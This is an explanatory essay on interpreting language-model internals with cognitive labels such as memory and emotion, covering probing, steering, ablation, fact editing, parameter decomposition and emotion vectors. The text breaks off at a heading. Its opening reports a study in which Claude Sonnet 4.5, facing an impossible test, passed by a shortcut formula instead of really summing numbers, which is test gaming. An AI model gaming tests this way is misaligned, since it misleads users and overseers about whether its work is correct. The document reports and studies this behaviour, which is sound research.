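# Using cognitive-science labels such as memory and emotion to interpret the internal computations of AI systems

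## What a cognitive label claims about a model's internals

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model, rather than what it outputs. Many of its recent findings are named with terms from psychology and neuroscience. Researchers describe parts of a language model as its "memory", a "global workspace" (a shared channel that makes information available to the rest of a system), or a representation of "fear". A cognitive label is a term of this kind applied to a model's internal state or process. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, argued that the study of neural networks was ready for a shift that psychology had already made. Behaviourists, who dominated psychology until the early 1960s, explained people by stimulus and response alone; their successors turned to mental representations and the processes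 that operate on them.

A coding exercise shows how much a label can matter. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. One of the tests had a time limit that no legitimate solution could meet. While the model worked, the researchers tracked a measurement they had named "desperate". It stayed low at first, rose as attempts failed, and fell after the model found a shortcut. The test lists all had evenly spaced entries, so a short formula could pass the tests without adding up the numbers.

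An engineer who sees that number rise has to decide what she can conclude from its name. From the same measurement, she might conclude only that the model is processing something to do with desperation, or that it is now more likely to cheat, that it is in the state a desperate person is in, or that it is suffering.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Davies and Khakzar, the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" splits into seven tokens: Vern, on, Durs, ley, and, Petunia, Durs. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and it writes by doing this repeatedly.

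It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream. In notation close to that of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026),

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

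where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. The feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Attention moves information between positions. At the second "Durs", for instance, the useful thing to know is what followed the first one. An attention head in an early layer adds to each position some information about the token just before it. A head in a later layer can then search from the final "Durs" for a position that came after an earlier "Durs", find "ley", and copy it forward. After the last layer the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities, and "ley" comes out on top.

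A cognitive label can apply to a model's parameters or to its activations. Parameters are the numbers set by training. They determine how each layer transforms its input and stay the same from one prompt to the next. Activations are the numbers the model computes while it processes a particular input. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 102.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, whose residual stream holds 4,096 numbers per token. Processing one token through every layer therefore produces nearly 200,000 activations in the residual stream alone. The label "desperate" applies to activations, which is why the reading could rise and fall within one task.

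A vector of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and much of interpretability relies on the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, known as the linear representation hypothesis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) lists sentiment, refusal, truthfulness and sycophancy among the properties that such directions can influence. Researchers measure how far an activation points along a direction by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. The "desperate" reading is a sum of this kind. With three dimensions instead of 4,096, an activation of (3, 1, 2) and a direction of (0.6, 0, 0.8) give 0.6 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4.

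A direction doesn't have to line up with a single unit, and a single unit often takes part in several concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more concepts than they have units by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Because these directions overlap slightly, a reading along one can pick up a little of the others, which is called interference.

### What probing, steering and ablation can establish

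A probe is a simple measurement that reads a label off activations, either a projection like the one above or a small classifier fitted to examples. Researchers have fitted probes that take a model's vectors for "The cat meows for dinner" and return determiner, noun, verb, preposition, noun. If a probe works on new text, the information is present at that layer. The model may not use that information, though, and Davies and Khakzar call this perhaps the most important concern about the method. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of refusal, where a model declines a request. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it, since some other concept in an earlier layer could be causing both the activations and the refusal.

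A probe can also be so powerful that it supplies the ability being tested for. Davies and Khakzar give the example of some image-captioning systems, which put a language model on top of a frozen image encoder. The language model is in effect a very powerful probe, and the ability to write captions belongs to it, not to the encoder. This example is a good argument for linear probes, though they miss whatever a model encodes non-linearly.

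Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, $a \leftarrow a + \alpha d$, to see how behaviour changes. If the behaviour appears, the direction looks sufficient for it, at least "in a context", as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts it. But researchers can make $\alpha$ as large as they like. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) re-examined a feature that earlier researchers had found in Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. The feature is more active when a question names a film, city, song or basketball player that the model gets facts wrong about, and steering with it makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li reproduced this effect on 400 such questions, raising the rate of declining from 33% to 79%. However, the vector they added was about twice as long as the residual-stream vector it was added to. When they instead set the feature to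 a high value within its ordinary range, at the token naming the entity, the rate changed by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. An out-of-range value at the same token changed it by 12 points. So the feature can control the behaviour, but this is only weak evidence that the model ordinarily uses it to do so.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines sufficiency using a stricter test called patching, in which the researcher copies an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a matched run that does not. Patching the Gemma feature reproduced about 0.12 of the natural difference between known and unknown names, with an error range that included zero. Patching a set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement in a much smaller model reproduced about 0.95 of the difference between singular and plural, so the test can be passed.

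In ablation, the researcher removes a component or direction, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average value, and checks what the model can no longer do. If a behaviour disappears, the component was necessary for it on the inputs tested. If the behaviour remains, the component may still contribute to it, because other parts of the model may carry the same information. Che and Li found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that transferred 0.89 of the known–unknown difference when they copied it in but accounted for only 0.07 when they removed it. The result also depends on how widely the direction is removed. Zeroing a refusal direction at one layer and one token cut refusals by 5 percentage points, while removing it at every layer and position cut them by 45.

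Then there is self-repair. After an ablation other components often shift, and part of the behaviour survives. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing new switches on when this happens. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models, and weakened the main signal by degrees where earlier work had simply deleted it. They write the contribution of a downstream component $r$ as

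$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, 1 in the intact model and 0 with the signal gone. Of 81 downstream directions, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and in 52 of those it was negative: the component had been working against the signal all along, and its opposition faded as the signal did. Take some invented numbers. A component pushes towards "true" with a force of 10 and a counterweight pushes back with 4, for a net 6. Deleting the component also releases the counterweight, so the researcher measures a drop of 6 and underrates a push of 10.

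Large ablation effects can also mislead. Davies and Khakzar point to cases in which knocking out randomly chosen parts of a network changed its behaviour about as much as knocking out the parts under study. Without a comparison to random ablations, a large effect may show only that the network is sensitive to damage in general.

### Marr's levels and two kinds of comparison

The researcher supplies the word "desperate", which none of these operations produces, and with it a comparison between a model and a mind. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that one can analyse an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the representations and procedure it uses, and the implementation level is the physical parts that carry out the procedure. At the computational level, for example, a cash register adds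 prices. Its algorithm may use decimal or binary numbers, and its physical parts may be gears or transistors.

Two systems can agree at one level of analysis and differ at the next. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, describe an experiment in which GPT-4 (2023) counted the letters in a list. Its accuracy was 97% when the correct answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in written text. A person and GPT-4 may both answer "30", and so agree about the problem and its solution, but a person who can count 30 letters can also count 29. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) makes the general point that a model can reproduce human behaviour without the cognitive process the experiment was meant to test, which is one reason to examine the model's internals.

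A cognitive label can rest on a functional mapping or a parameter-level analogy. A functional mapping matches a model's internals to a cognitive category by the job they do. For example, "memory" might mean whatever stores information and supplies it later. This is a claim at Marr's computational and algorithmic levels, so it would still hold if the hardware changed completely. A parameter-level analogy matches parts to parts. It might compare the parameters connecting units with the synapses connecting neurons, or the units with the neurons. This is a claim at the implementation level, so a difference between the parts counts directly against it.

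Researchers disagree about where interpretability belongs on this scheme. Ku and colleagues place activation analysis and patching at the implementation level, alongside brain scans and single-neuron recordings. Davies and Khakzar place the study of what a model represents, and of what operations it performs, at the level of representations and algorithms. They seem to disagree about whether to sort methods by what they examine or alter, or by the conclusions they are used to support. A probe reads activations, which are the closest thing in a network to neural firing, but the label "desperate" names a representation. Ku and colleagues grant that neural networks blur the line between the two levels. For cognitive labels, sorting by the conclusion is more useful, because a researcher can measure individual units without claiming that they resemble neurons.

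### Four claims of rising strength

The engineer's four possible conclusions from the "desperate" reading are then as follows.

1. The representation claim: the model represents the concept of desperation.
2. The influence claim: that representation affects what the model does.
3. The role claim: the state does the job in the model that desperation does in people.
4. The feeling claim: the model feels desperate, or feels something.

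The representation claim is modest, because a model can represent desperation without being desperate. Representing desperation helps a model predict text about desperate characters. The main evidence for such a representation is a probe that detects the concept in new text, including text that never uses the word. This evidence is not quite enough, because a representation in the full sense must be usable by later computation, and a probe cannot show that it is.

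Testing the influence claim requires interventions, and Che and Li's warning about unnatural values applies to them. Sofroniew and colleagues steered with the "desperate" direction and found that this changed how often the model cheated on coding tasks. But even a solid result of this kind is about averages. Joshi and colleagues distinguish whether changing A changes B over a set of prompts from whether changing A would have changed B for one particular input. The engineer is looking at one run. Although steering raises the rate of cheating across many runs, she cannot conclude from this that the rise in the reading caused the cheating in this one.

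The role claim requires researchers to first describe the role desperation plays in people: what causes it, how it changes their choices, how long it lasts and what ends it. They can then test whether each part of the description holds in the model. Inferring the state directly from the signal, without such a description, is what neuroscientists call reverse inference. Functional mapping, done properly, is an attempt to establish a role claim, which presupposes the other two claims because a state cannot play desperation's role in a model without carrying the relevant information and affecting behaviour.

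The claim that a system feels something does not follow in the same way. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, divides Marr's implementation level into three: a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of an organism, and the coupling between an organism and its environment. If feeling depends on any of these, two systems could share every representation and procedure and still differ in whether they feel anything. That would be impossible if feeling depended on the procedure alone. Probing, steering and ablation provide evidence about representation, influence and role, so a researcher could complete every item on the list for desperation without getting evidence that favors either theory of feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues, who describe "functional emotions" in Claude, explicitly leave open whether it has subjective experience.

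## Comparing functions or comparing parameters: memory as the test case

Memory is an easier label to study than desperation because a language model clearly retains information and uses it later, but it is less clear which part of the model the label should apply to. Human memory serves several functions, and several parts of a model might perform each one. Researchers also have to choose whether to compare the model with human memory at the level of functions or parameters.

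### The jobs that the word covers

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of human memory. Semantic memory is lasting knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, which most people know without recalling when they learned it. Episodic memory is memory of particular events, such as a trip to Paris last spring. Working memory holds a small amount of information for a few seconds while a person uses it, such as a phone number they are dialling.

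A language model has four obvious candidates for these functions: its parameters, attention over its context (the text it is currently processing), the residual stream, and notes saved to a file. Many agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps, write such notes and read them later.

| Candidate | What it stores | How long it retains it | How the model retrieves it | What updates it |
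|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Facts, general patterns and some verbatim passages from the training text | Until someone retrains or edits the model | The input matches a pattern learned in training | Training, or a direct edit |
| Attention over the context | A key and a value for each token so far | Until the text leaves the context | The current position searches the earlier keys | Each new token adds an entry |
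| Residual stream | Intermediate results at one token position | One pass through the layers | Later layers read it directly | Each layer adds to it |
| External notes | Text that the agent chose to write down | Until someone or something deletes the file | The agent opens the file, which puts the text back into the context | The agent rewrites the file |

These rows only partly match the human kinds of memory. Parameters are the natural match for semantic memory. Attention over the context is temporary, like working memory, but it keeps particular items in order, like episodic memory. It can also cover thousands of tokens, while a person can hold only a handful of digits in mind. External notes are more like a diary than like anything in a person's head.

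A role claim about memory therefore has to specify which properties matter. In a classic result that Ku and colleagues describe, people react faster to "a canary can sing" than to "a canary can fly". One explanation is that the mind links canaries to singing directly, and to flying only through the concept of a bird. A transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so it can't show this effect as a difference in processing time. A researcher who considers the effect part of semantic memory's role would need a substitute measure, perhaps the layer at which the answer first becomes decodable. If by semantic memory she only means that the system stores facts and supplies them when relevant, she can ignore the effect.

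### Feed-forward layers as key-value memories

The best-known account of memory in a transformer's parameters concerns the feed-forward layers, which contain about two-thirds of them. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, noticed that the formula for these layers is almost the same as the formula for a key-value memory, a device that compares an input with a set of stored keys and returns the values belonging to those that match:

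$$\text{FF}(x) = f(xK^\top)V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the vector at one token position. Each key $k_i$ is a row of the layer's first parameter matrix, and each value $v_i$ is a row of its second. $f$ is typically a function like ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. So the layer measures how well $x$ matches each key and adds up the values, weighting each one by its key's match.

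As an invented example, suppose a layer has only two keys, $k_1 = (2, 0)$, which responds to text about fashion, and $k_2 = (0, 0.5)$, which responds to text about the Roman Empire. For simplicity, let each value be a list of scores for the next words Paris, London and Rome, with $v_1 = (4, 3, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 5, 6)$. An input of $(1, -2)$ matches the fashion key with strength 2 and the Roman key with strength −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is 2 × (4, 3, 0) = (8, 6, 0), so Paris scores highest. An input of $(1, 2)$ matches the keys with strengths 2 and 1. The output is 2 × (4, 3, 0) + (0, 5, 6) = (8, 11, 6), so London scores highest, though it doesn't have the top score in either memory.

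Geva and colleagues tested whether real keys respond to recognisable patterns. They sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and found the 25 sentence beginnings that best matched each one. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every key. A key in the lowest layer matched text ending in the word "substitutes", while one in the highest matched text about television shows. In general, lower layers responded to wording and higher layers to topics.

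The evidence about values is weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top-scoring word matched the word that followed its key's best-matching example in up to 3.5% of cases. Chance would give 0.0004%, so the values clearly carry some information about the next word, but the rate was close to zero in the first ten layers. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls knowledge retrieval "one interpretation" of the feed-forward layer, which seems about the right degree of confidence.

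Labelling a key by its best matches can also mislead. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, recounts a 2021 case in which researchers found a compelling pattern in the sentences that most activated one unit of BERT, an early language model. On a different dataset, the same unit responded most strongly to quite different sentences. Geva and colleagues drew all their examples from one dataset, and only one student examined each key, so some of the patterns might not hold elsewhere.

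A layer's output also usually combines several memories. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 memories in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top word differed from the top words of all its memories, as with London in the example. So it is reasonable to say that feed-forward parameters store associations and that matching inputs retrieve them, but we can't expect each fact to have its own memory.

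Although this account concerns parameters, it isn't a parameter-level analogy, since it compares the parameters with a kind of computer memory and makes no reference to synapses. Attention has nearly the same form. For a query $q$ at the current position, and leaving out a scaling factor, an attention head computes

$$\sum_t w_t\, v_t, \qquad w = \text{softmax}(q \cdot k_1,\ q \cdot k_2,\ \ldots)$$

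where softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The head computes these keys and values from the tokens in the context, whereas the feed-forward layer's keys and values are fixed parameters. Geva and colleagues mention earlier work by Sukhbaatar and others, who moved the feed-forward parameters into the attention layers as permanent extra entries, and found that the resulting model worked. By function, then, the two operations belong together as retrieval by matching. Someone who compared parts would put them in different categories.

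### Finding a fact and changing it

If feed-forward parameters store facts, it should be possible to locate a particular fact and change it. Meng and colleagues (2022) introduced a method for each step. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether locating a fact helps to change it.

The method for finding facts is causal tracing, a form of patching. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", and the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. She then adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. Next she runs the noised prompt again and copies in the vectors from the clean run at one token and a few neighbouring layers. The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that this restores. If copying vectors at layers 4 to 8 raised the probability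 of "Seattle" to 0.46, the tracing effect would be about one half.

The editing method, ROME, makes a small change to the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, the one that contains the values. Writing $h$ for the vector of match strengths that this matrix receives,

$$W' = W + uv^\top, \qquad W'h = Wh + (v \cdot h)\,u$$

The edit adds the vector $u$ to the output when $h$ points along $v$, and doesn't change the output when $h$ is at right angles to $v$. If $v$ matches the Space Needle and $u$ favours another city, the model will give the new answer and, ideally, keep its other facts. The matrix $uv^\top$ is called rank-one, which means that it responds to a single input direction and produces output along a single direction.

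Hase and colleagues applied both methods to 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. If ROME works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best at layers where the tracing effect is large. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

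Part of the reason may be that ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report that the result generalises to other editing methods, models and measures of success. They also tried a version of the task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to restore the correct answer to a noised prompt. In that version, tracing did help to predict success, but the choice of layer was still a much better predictor.

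The experiment shows that one can change a model's answer without editing the place where the original answer came from. An edit at layer 6 can write the new city into the residual stream whichever layer supplied "Seattle". Tracing may still be right about where the activations carry a fact. But researchers have often used successful edits to confirm that they had found where a fact is stored, and the experiment undermines that inference. This problem applies generally to parameter-level claims about memory. Ku and colleagues mention that neuroscientists have implanted false memories by manipulating particular groups of neurons, and there too, creating a memory somewhere doesn't establish that a natural memory of the same thing would be there.

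### Separating recitation from general skills

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) found that the parameters a model uses to recite text differ, at least partly, from those it uses to reason. They measured curvature, which is how sharply the model's prediction error rises when one shifts its parameters in a given direction.

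For a single memorised passage, some directions are very sharp, because a small shift makes the model lose the exact wording. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose that each of 1,000 passages has its own direction, with a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for all the others. Across the whole set, the average curvature of each of these directions is only 0.1. A direction that every passage uses, with a curvature of 5 each time, has an average of 5. So on average general mechanisms lie along curved directions and memorised details along flat ones. (These numbers are invented too.)

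Merullo and colleagues estimated curvature for OLMo-2 7B, an open model with public training data, using about 20 million tokens. They split its feed-forward matrices into components and removed those with the lowest curvature from three of the later layers. The share of memorised test passages that the model reproduced exactly fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, it fell to 16.1%. An earlier method, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which parameters to switch off, suppressed the passages about as well, but the model still reproduced 60% of the quotations.

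Other abilities suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Performance kept after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with a source text in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without a source text | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

One would expect the gap between the two kinds of factual question if facts in the parameters and facts in the context are separate forms of memory. Neuropsychologists reason similarly when a patient loses one kind of memory and keeps another.

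The result for mathematics fits less well, since people don't normally classify arithmetic as memory. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that exact calculation may need directions that the model uses for little else, but their data don't show which explanation is right. The edit also affected some facts more than others. Accuracy barely changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies. "Semantic memory" would therefore be too broad a name for whatever the edit removed.

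Two results call for caution. The edit made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, and a simpler procedure, which ranks components by their size in the matrix and ignores curvature, suppressed recitation almost equally well, with 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations still recited. Activations provide better evidence for curvature. At layer 22, the flatter half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised text than to ordinary text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text.

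### Splitting parameters into mechanisms

Ranking parameters by curvature shows how widely the model uses them, but not what any of them do. Parameter decomposition aims to find that out. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into a model's parameters, it is natural to look for them there. According to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), standard ways of splitting a matrix aren't enough because they handle only one layer at a time and can't separate mechanisms in superposition. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation the approach needs, but still worked with very small models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then applied it to a complete but tiny language model, with 67 million parameters and four layers.

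The method writes each parameter matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$. Each piece has the same form as a ROME edit, so it reads from one direction and writes to another. On any given input, the model should need only a few pieces, and removing any combination of the others should not change the output. An algorithm checks this by searching for the combination whose removal changes the output most.

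This last requirement makes the pieces informative. Without it, the method could create one piece for each training text, tuned to give the right output for that text and switched off for the rest. This decomposition would reproduce the model's behaviour perfectly, but as a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. Searching over combinations also detects pieces that cancel out. If one piece raises an output and another lowers it equally, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone shows that they are active.

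The decomposition has just under 10,000 pieces in regular use, and the model needs about 205 of them at each token. Many have clear roles. One responds to words like "and", "or" and "but", and another to words about time, such as "December" and "2002".

The model's closing of brackets is the nearest thing here to working memory. After `< u , v` it gives the closing bracket `>` a probability of 0.547, which requires retaining that a bracket is open and which kind it is. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this information from the opening bracket to the current position through three attention layers. Removing the relevant output pieces of the first layer lowered the probability of `>` to 0.015. Removing those of the second layer also lowered it, to 0.02, but raised the probability of `)` from 0.079 to 0.279. In the second case, the model apparently still retained that a bracket was open, but not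 which kind.

The decomposition is far from complete. With only the pieces that the method classed as necessary, the model performed about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The worst-case search also does more damage the longer it runs, and after 320 steps the output was almost 50 times further from the original than after 20 steps, on the measure used. So pieces that the method classed as unnecessary can still matter in some combinations.

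Bushnaq and colleagues also tried editing the model by hand. They took a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon, and changed its write direction so that the model would follow it with "o" to make a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose an easy case. For now, direct editing is not the most effective way to change behaviour, but it has the advantage that one can say what it changes.

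### Matching memory by its function

A functional mapping starts instead from a description of human memory. For episodic memory, the obvious candidate is the induction head, the kind of attention head that found the earlier "Durs" and copied "ley" forward in the Dursley example. In 2024, Ji-An and colleagues compared these heads with models of human episodic recall. The two are similar in the order they retrieve items. When people recall a list of words, they tend to follow each word with one from a nearby position in the list, more often a later one than an earlier one. An induction head similarly matches the current text to an earlier passage and retrieves what came next.

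That is one of several properties of episodic memory. An induction head works only while the text is still in the context, whereas people can recall an event years later. The head also doesn't need to represent when or where something happened, beyond its position in the text. "Episodic retrieval" may be a fair label for the operation, but "episodic memory" suggests these other properties too.

The functional description does have an advantage over one that names parts. The Dursley example also needed a head in an earlier layer, which researchers call a "previous-token head". The model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied has such a head, but several others also attend to recent tokens. They found that much of this attention comes from one query piece and one key piece, which are active on nearly every token and spread over several heads. Removing the query piece reduced attention to recent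 tokens far more than removing any other. "Previous-token" is therefore a good name for the function, but several heads share that function.

For working memory, Ku and colleagues describe tests on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. People who briefly see several coloured shapes may combine their features wrongly, for example reporting a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle. Vision-language models make similar mistakes when they describe a scene with several objects, and they make more of them when the objects are easier to confuse. They also find a distinctive object reliably, but when only a combination of features distinguishes the target, they do worse as the number of distractors increases. Ku and colleagues infer that both people and these models process several objects at once using shared representations of colour and shape, which interfere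 with each other.

Shared errors of this kind are better evidence than shared successes, because fewer procedures produce the same wrong answer than produce the right one. But the tests measure only behaviour, and they concern interference between items. Human working memory also fades within seconds and withstands some distraction, and a model could match people's confusions without having either property. The bracket experiments intervene directly on the stored information but don't compare the result with people. I expect a convincing functional mapping to need both direct intervention and comparison with people.

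### Units and neurons, parameters and synapses

Superposition makes it hard to compare a model's units to neurons. Suppose three concepts share two units, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative readings to zero gives 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two concepts are present together, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both concepts seem half as strong as they are. The scheme works as long as concepts rarely occur together. But neither unit stands for a single concept, and the first unit's value changes with all three.

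Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues conclude in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that networks don't divide naturally into units, attention heads or layers. Attention heads, like single units, respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to extend over more than one layer. In 2026, Anthropic's researchers described a set of representations that Claude is disposed to put into words, which they call the J-space. It doesn't divide naturally into units either, because it consists of directions spread over ordinary units.

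This makes models more like brains in one respect, since neuroscientists have also found neurons that respond to several kinds of feature, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. Early interpretability researchers borrowed from neuroscience the idea that the single neuron is the basic functional unit, which has run into difficulties in both fields. A resemblance between units and neurons would therefore give little reason to look for "the memory unit" in a model.

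The analogy between parameters and synapses fits training better than use. Learning changes the strength of connections in both models and brains. But a person's synapses keep changing during a conversation, while a deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed. If a user tells the model her name, the name is stored in the context and perhaps in a file of notes, not in the parameters. A transformer also applies the same parameters at every token position, which can mean thousands of positions at once, while each synapse operates in only one place.

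### Top-down reading and mechanisms without names

The AI Frontiers essay argues that researchers should mostly stop trying to explain models from their smallest parts. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron. The essay recommends starting with representations, meaning patterns of activity across many units, and using them to detect and control properties such as honesty. Its author works on these methods and may therefore favour them.

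An advanced model's parameters can fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can grasp might fill a paragraph. The essay suggests that if so short an explanation were possible, the model itself could probably have been much smaller. Parameter decomposition partly answers this argument because it doesn't need to explain the whole model at once, and about 2% of the pieces are enough for any one token. But Bushnaq and colleagues needed 158 pieces to account for a single closing bracket, which supports the essay. A version with 14 pieces looked adequate but failed completely when they tested it with the worst-case search.

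The essay also cites past results. Researchers at DeepMind needed months to find the units involved in one task in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and those units did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. These are serious disappointments, though the essay predates the decomposition of a complete language model, and sparse autoencoders analyse activations rather than parameters.

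The essay correctly says that short explanations leave out rare situations, which are often the dangerous ones. But this objection applies at least as strongly to top-down reading, because a single direction labeled "honesty" is a much shorter explanation than 158 pieces.

The main argument for studying mechanisms directly is that a researcher who looks for human concepts can find only the ones she thought of. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish between finding components for given roles and finding the roles of given components. Their example is modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks, in which 9 + 5 = 2. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. A small transformer learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which represents numbers as waves, and researchers understood it only after reverse-engineering the network. A researcher probing for "carrying" or "memory of sums" would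 have missed this method or, worse, might have found something correlated with it and mislabeled it.

The better approach depends on what someone needs to know. If an agent has to respect an instruction it read an hour ago, a functional test is better. Researchers can vary the delay and the distractions to see when the instruction stops affecting behaviour, and intervene on the activations that seem to carry it. Those activations need not resemble a brain's. If a developer wants to stop a model from reciting private text, she has to work on the parameters, because they hold the text between conversations. Parameter-level work is also better when a model does something that no familiar concept predicts, as with the edited model that could set out a sum but not complete it. Direct analogies with synapses and neurons are useful mainly for suggesting experiments, whose results don't depend on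 the analogy.

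## Finding emotion representations and testing what they cause

Nothing in a transformer's design resembles an emotion the way a feed-forward layer resembles a key-value memory, so Sofroniew and colleagues started from examples. They collected text that conveys a particular emotion, identified what was distinctive about the model's activations on it, and tested whether that pattern affects the model's behaviour. For each emotion, they extracted an emotion vector, a direction in activation space that represents that emotion concept. They computed 171 of these for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one for each word on a list from "afraid" to "worthless".

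### From stories to vectors

The examples are one-paragraph stories written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each prompt specified a topic, such as an employee who has to train their replacement, and an emotion for the main character. There were 12 stories for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions, or 205,200 in total. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, physical sensations, dialogue, thoughts and setting. Otherwise, the "desperate" vector might only detect the word "desperate". Every emotion had the same topics, because if the desperate stories were all about evictions and the calm ones all about gardens, the "desperate" vector might represent housing instead. The researchers also read ten stories for each of thirty emotions to check that the content was right.

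They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream. Within each story they averaged over the tokens from the 50th onwards, since the opening words may not yet reveal what the character feels. Averaging again over all the stories for an emotion $e$ gives a mean activation $m_e$. This still includes whatever the stories have in common, such as being English prose about people, so the researchers subtracted the mean over all emotions:

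$$v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j} m_j$$

The last step removes variation that has nothing to do with emotion. For this the researchers generated dialogues in which a person asks a factual or practical question and an AI answers without any feeling or pleasantries. They found the directions along which activations on these dialogues varied most, known as principal components, and took enough of them to account for half of the variance. Differences between emotionless texts can't be differences in emotion, so the researchers removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along these components $p_k$:

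$$v_e' = v_e - \sum_k (v_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

As an invented example with three dimensions, suppose the mean activations are (10, 4, 3) for "afraid", (10, −2, 1) for "calm" and (10, 1, 2) for "angry". Their average is (10, 1, 2), and subtracting it leaves (0, 3, 1) for "afraid". If neutral dialogues vary mainly along the third dimension, perhaps because it reflects sentence length, the last step removes that dimension and leaves (0, 3, 0). Sofroniew and colleagues report that this step made the readings less noisy from token to token, but that their main findings hold without it.

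The recipe doesn't keep the story writer's habits out of the vectors. Claude often conveys fear through pounding hearts and sweaty palms, and a vector could pick up this stock imagery. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports signs of this. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new set of 205,200 stories and applied the recipe to a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that had not been trained as an assistant. Sixteen vectors for varieties of fear shared most of their strongest examples in ordinary text, and Hollowell compares them to a "single racing-heart detector". So the strongest readings may not distinguish "frightened" from "scared".

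### What the vectors respond to

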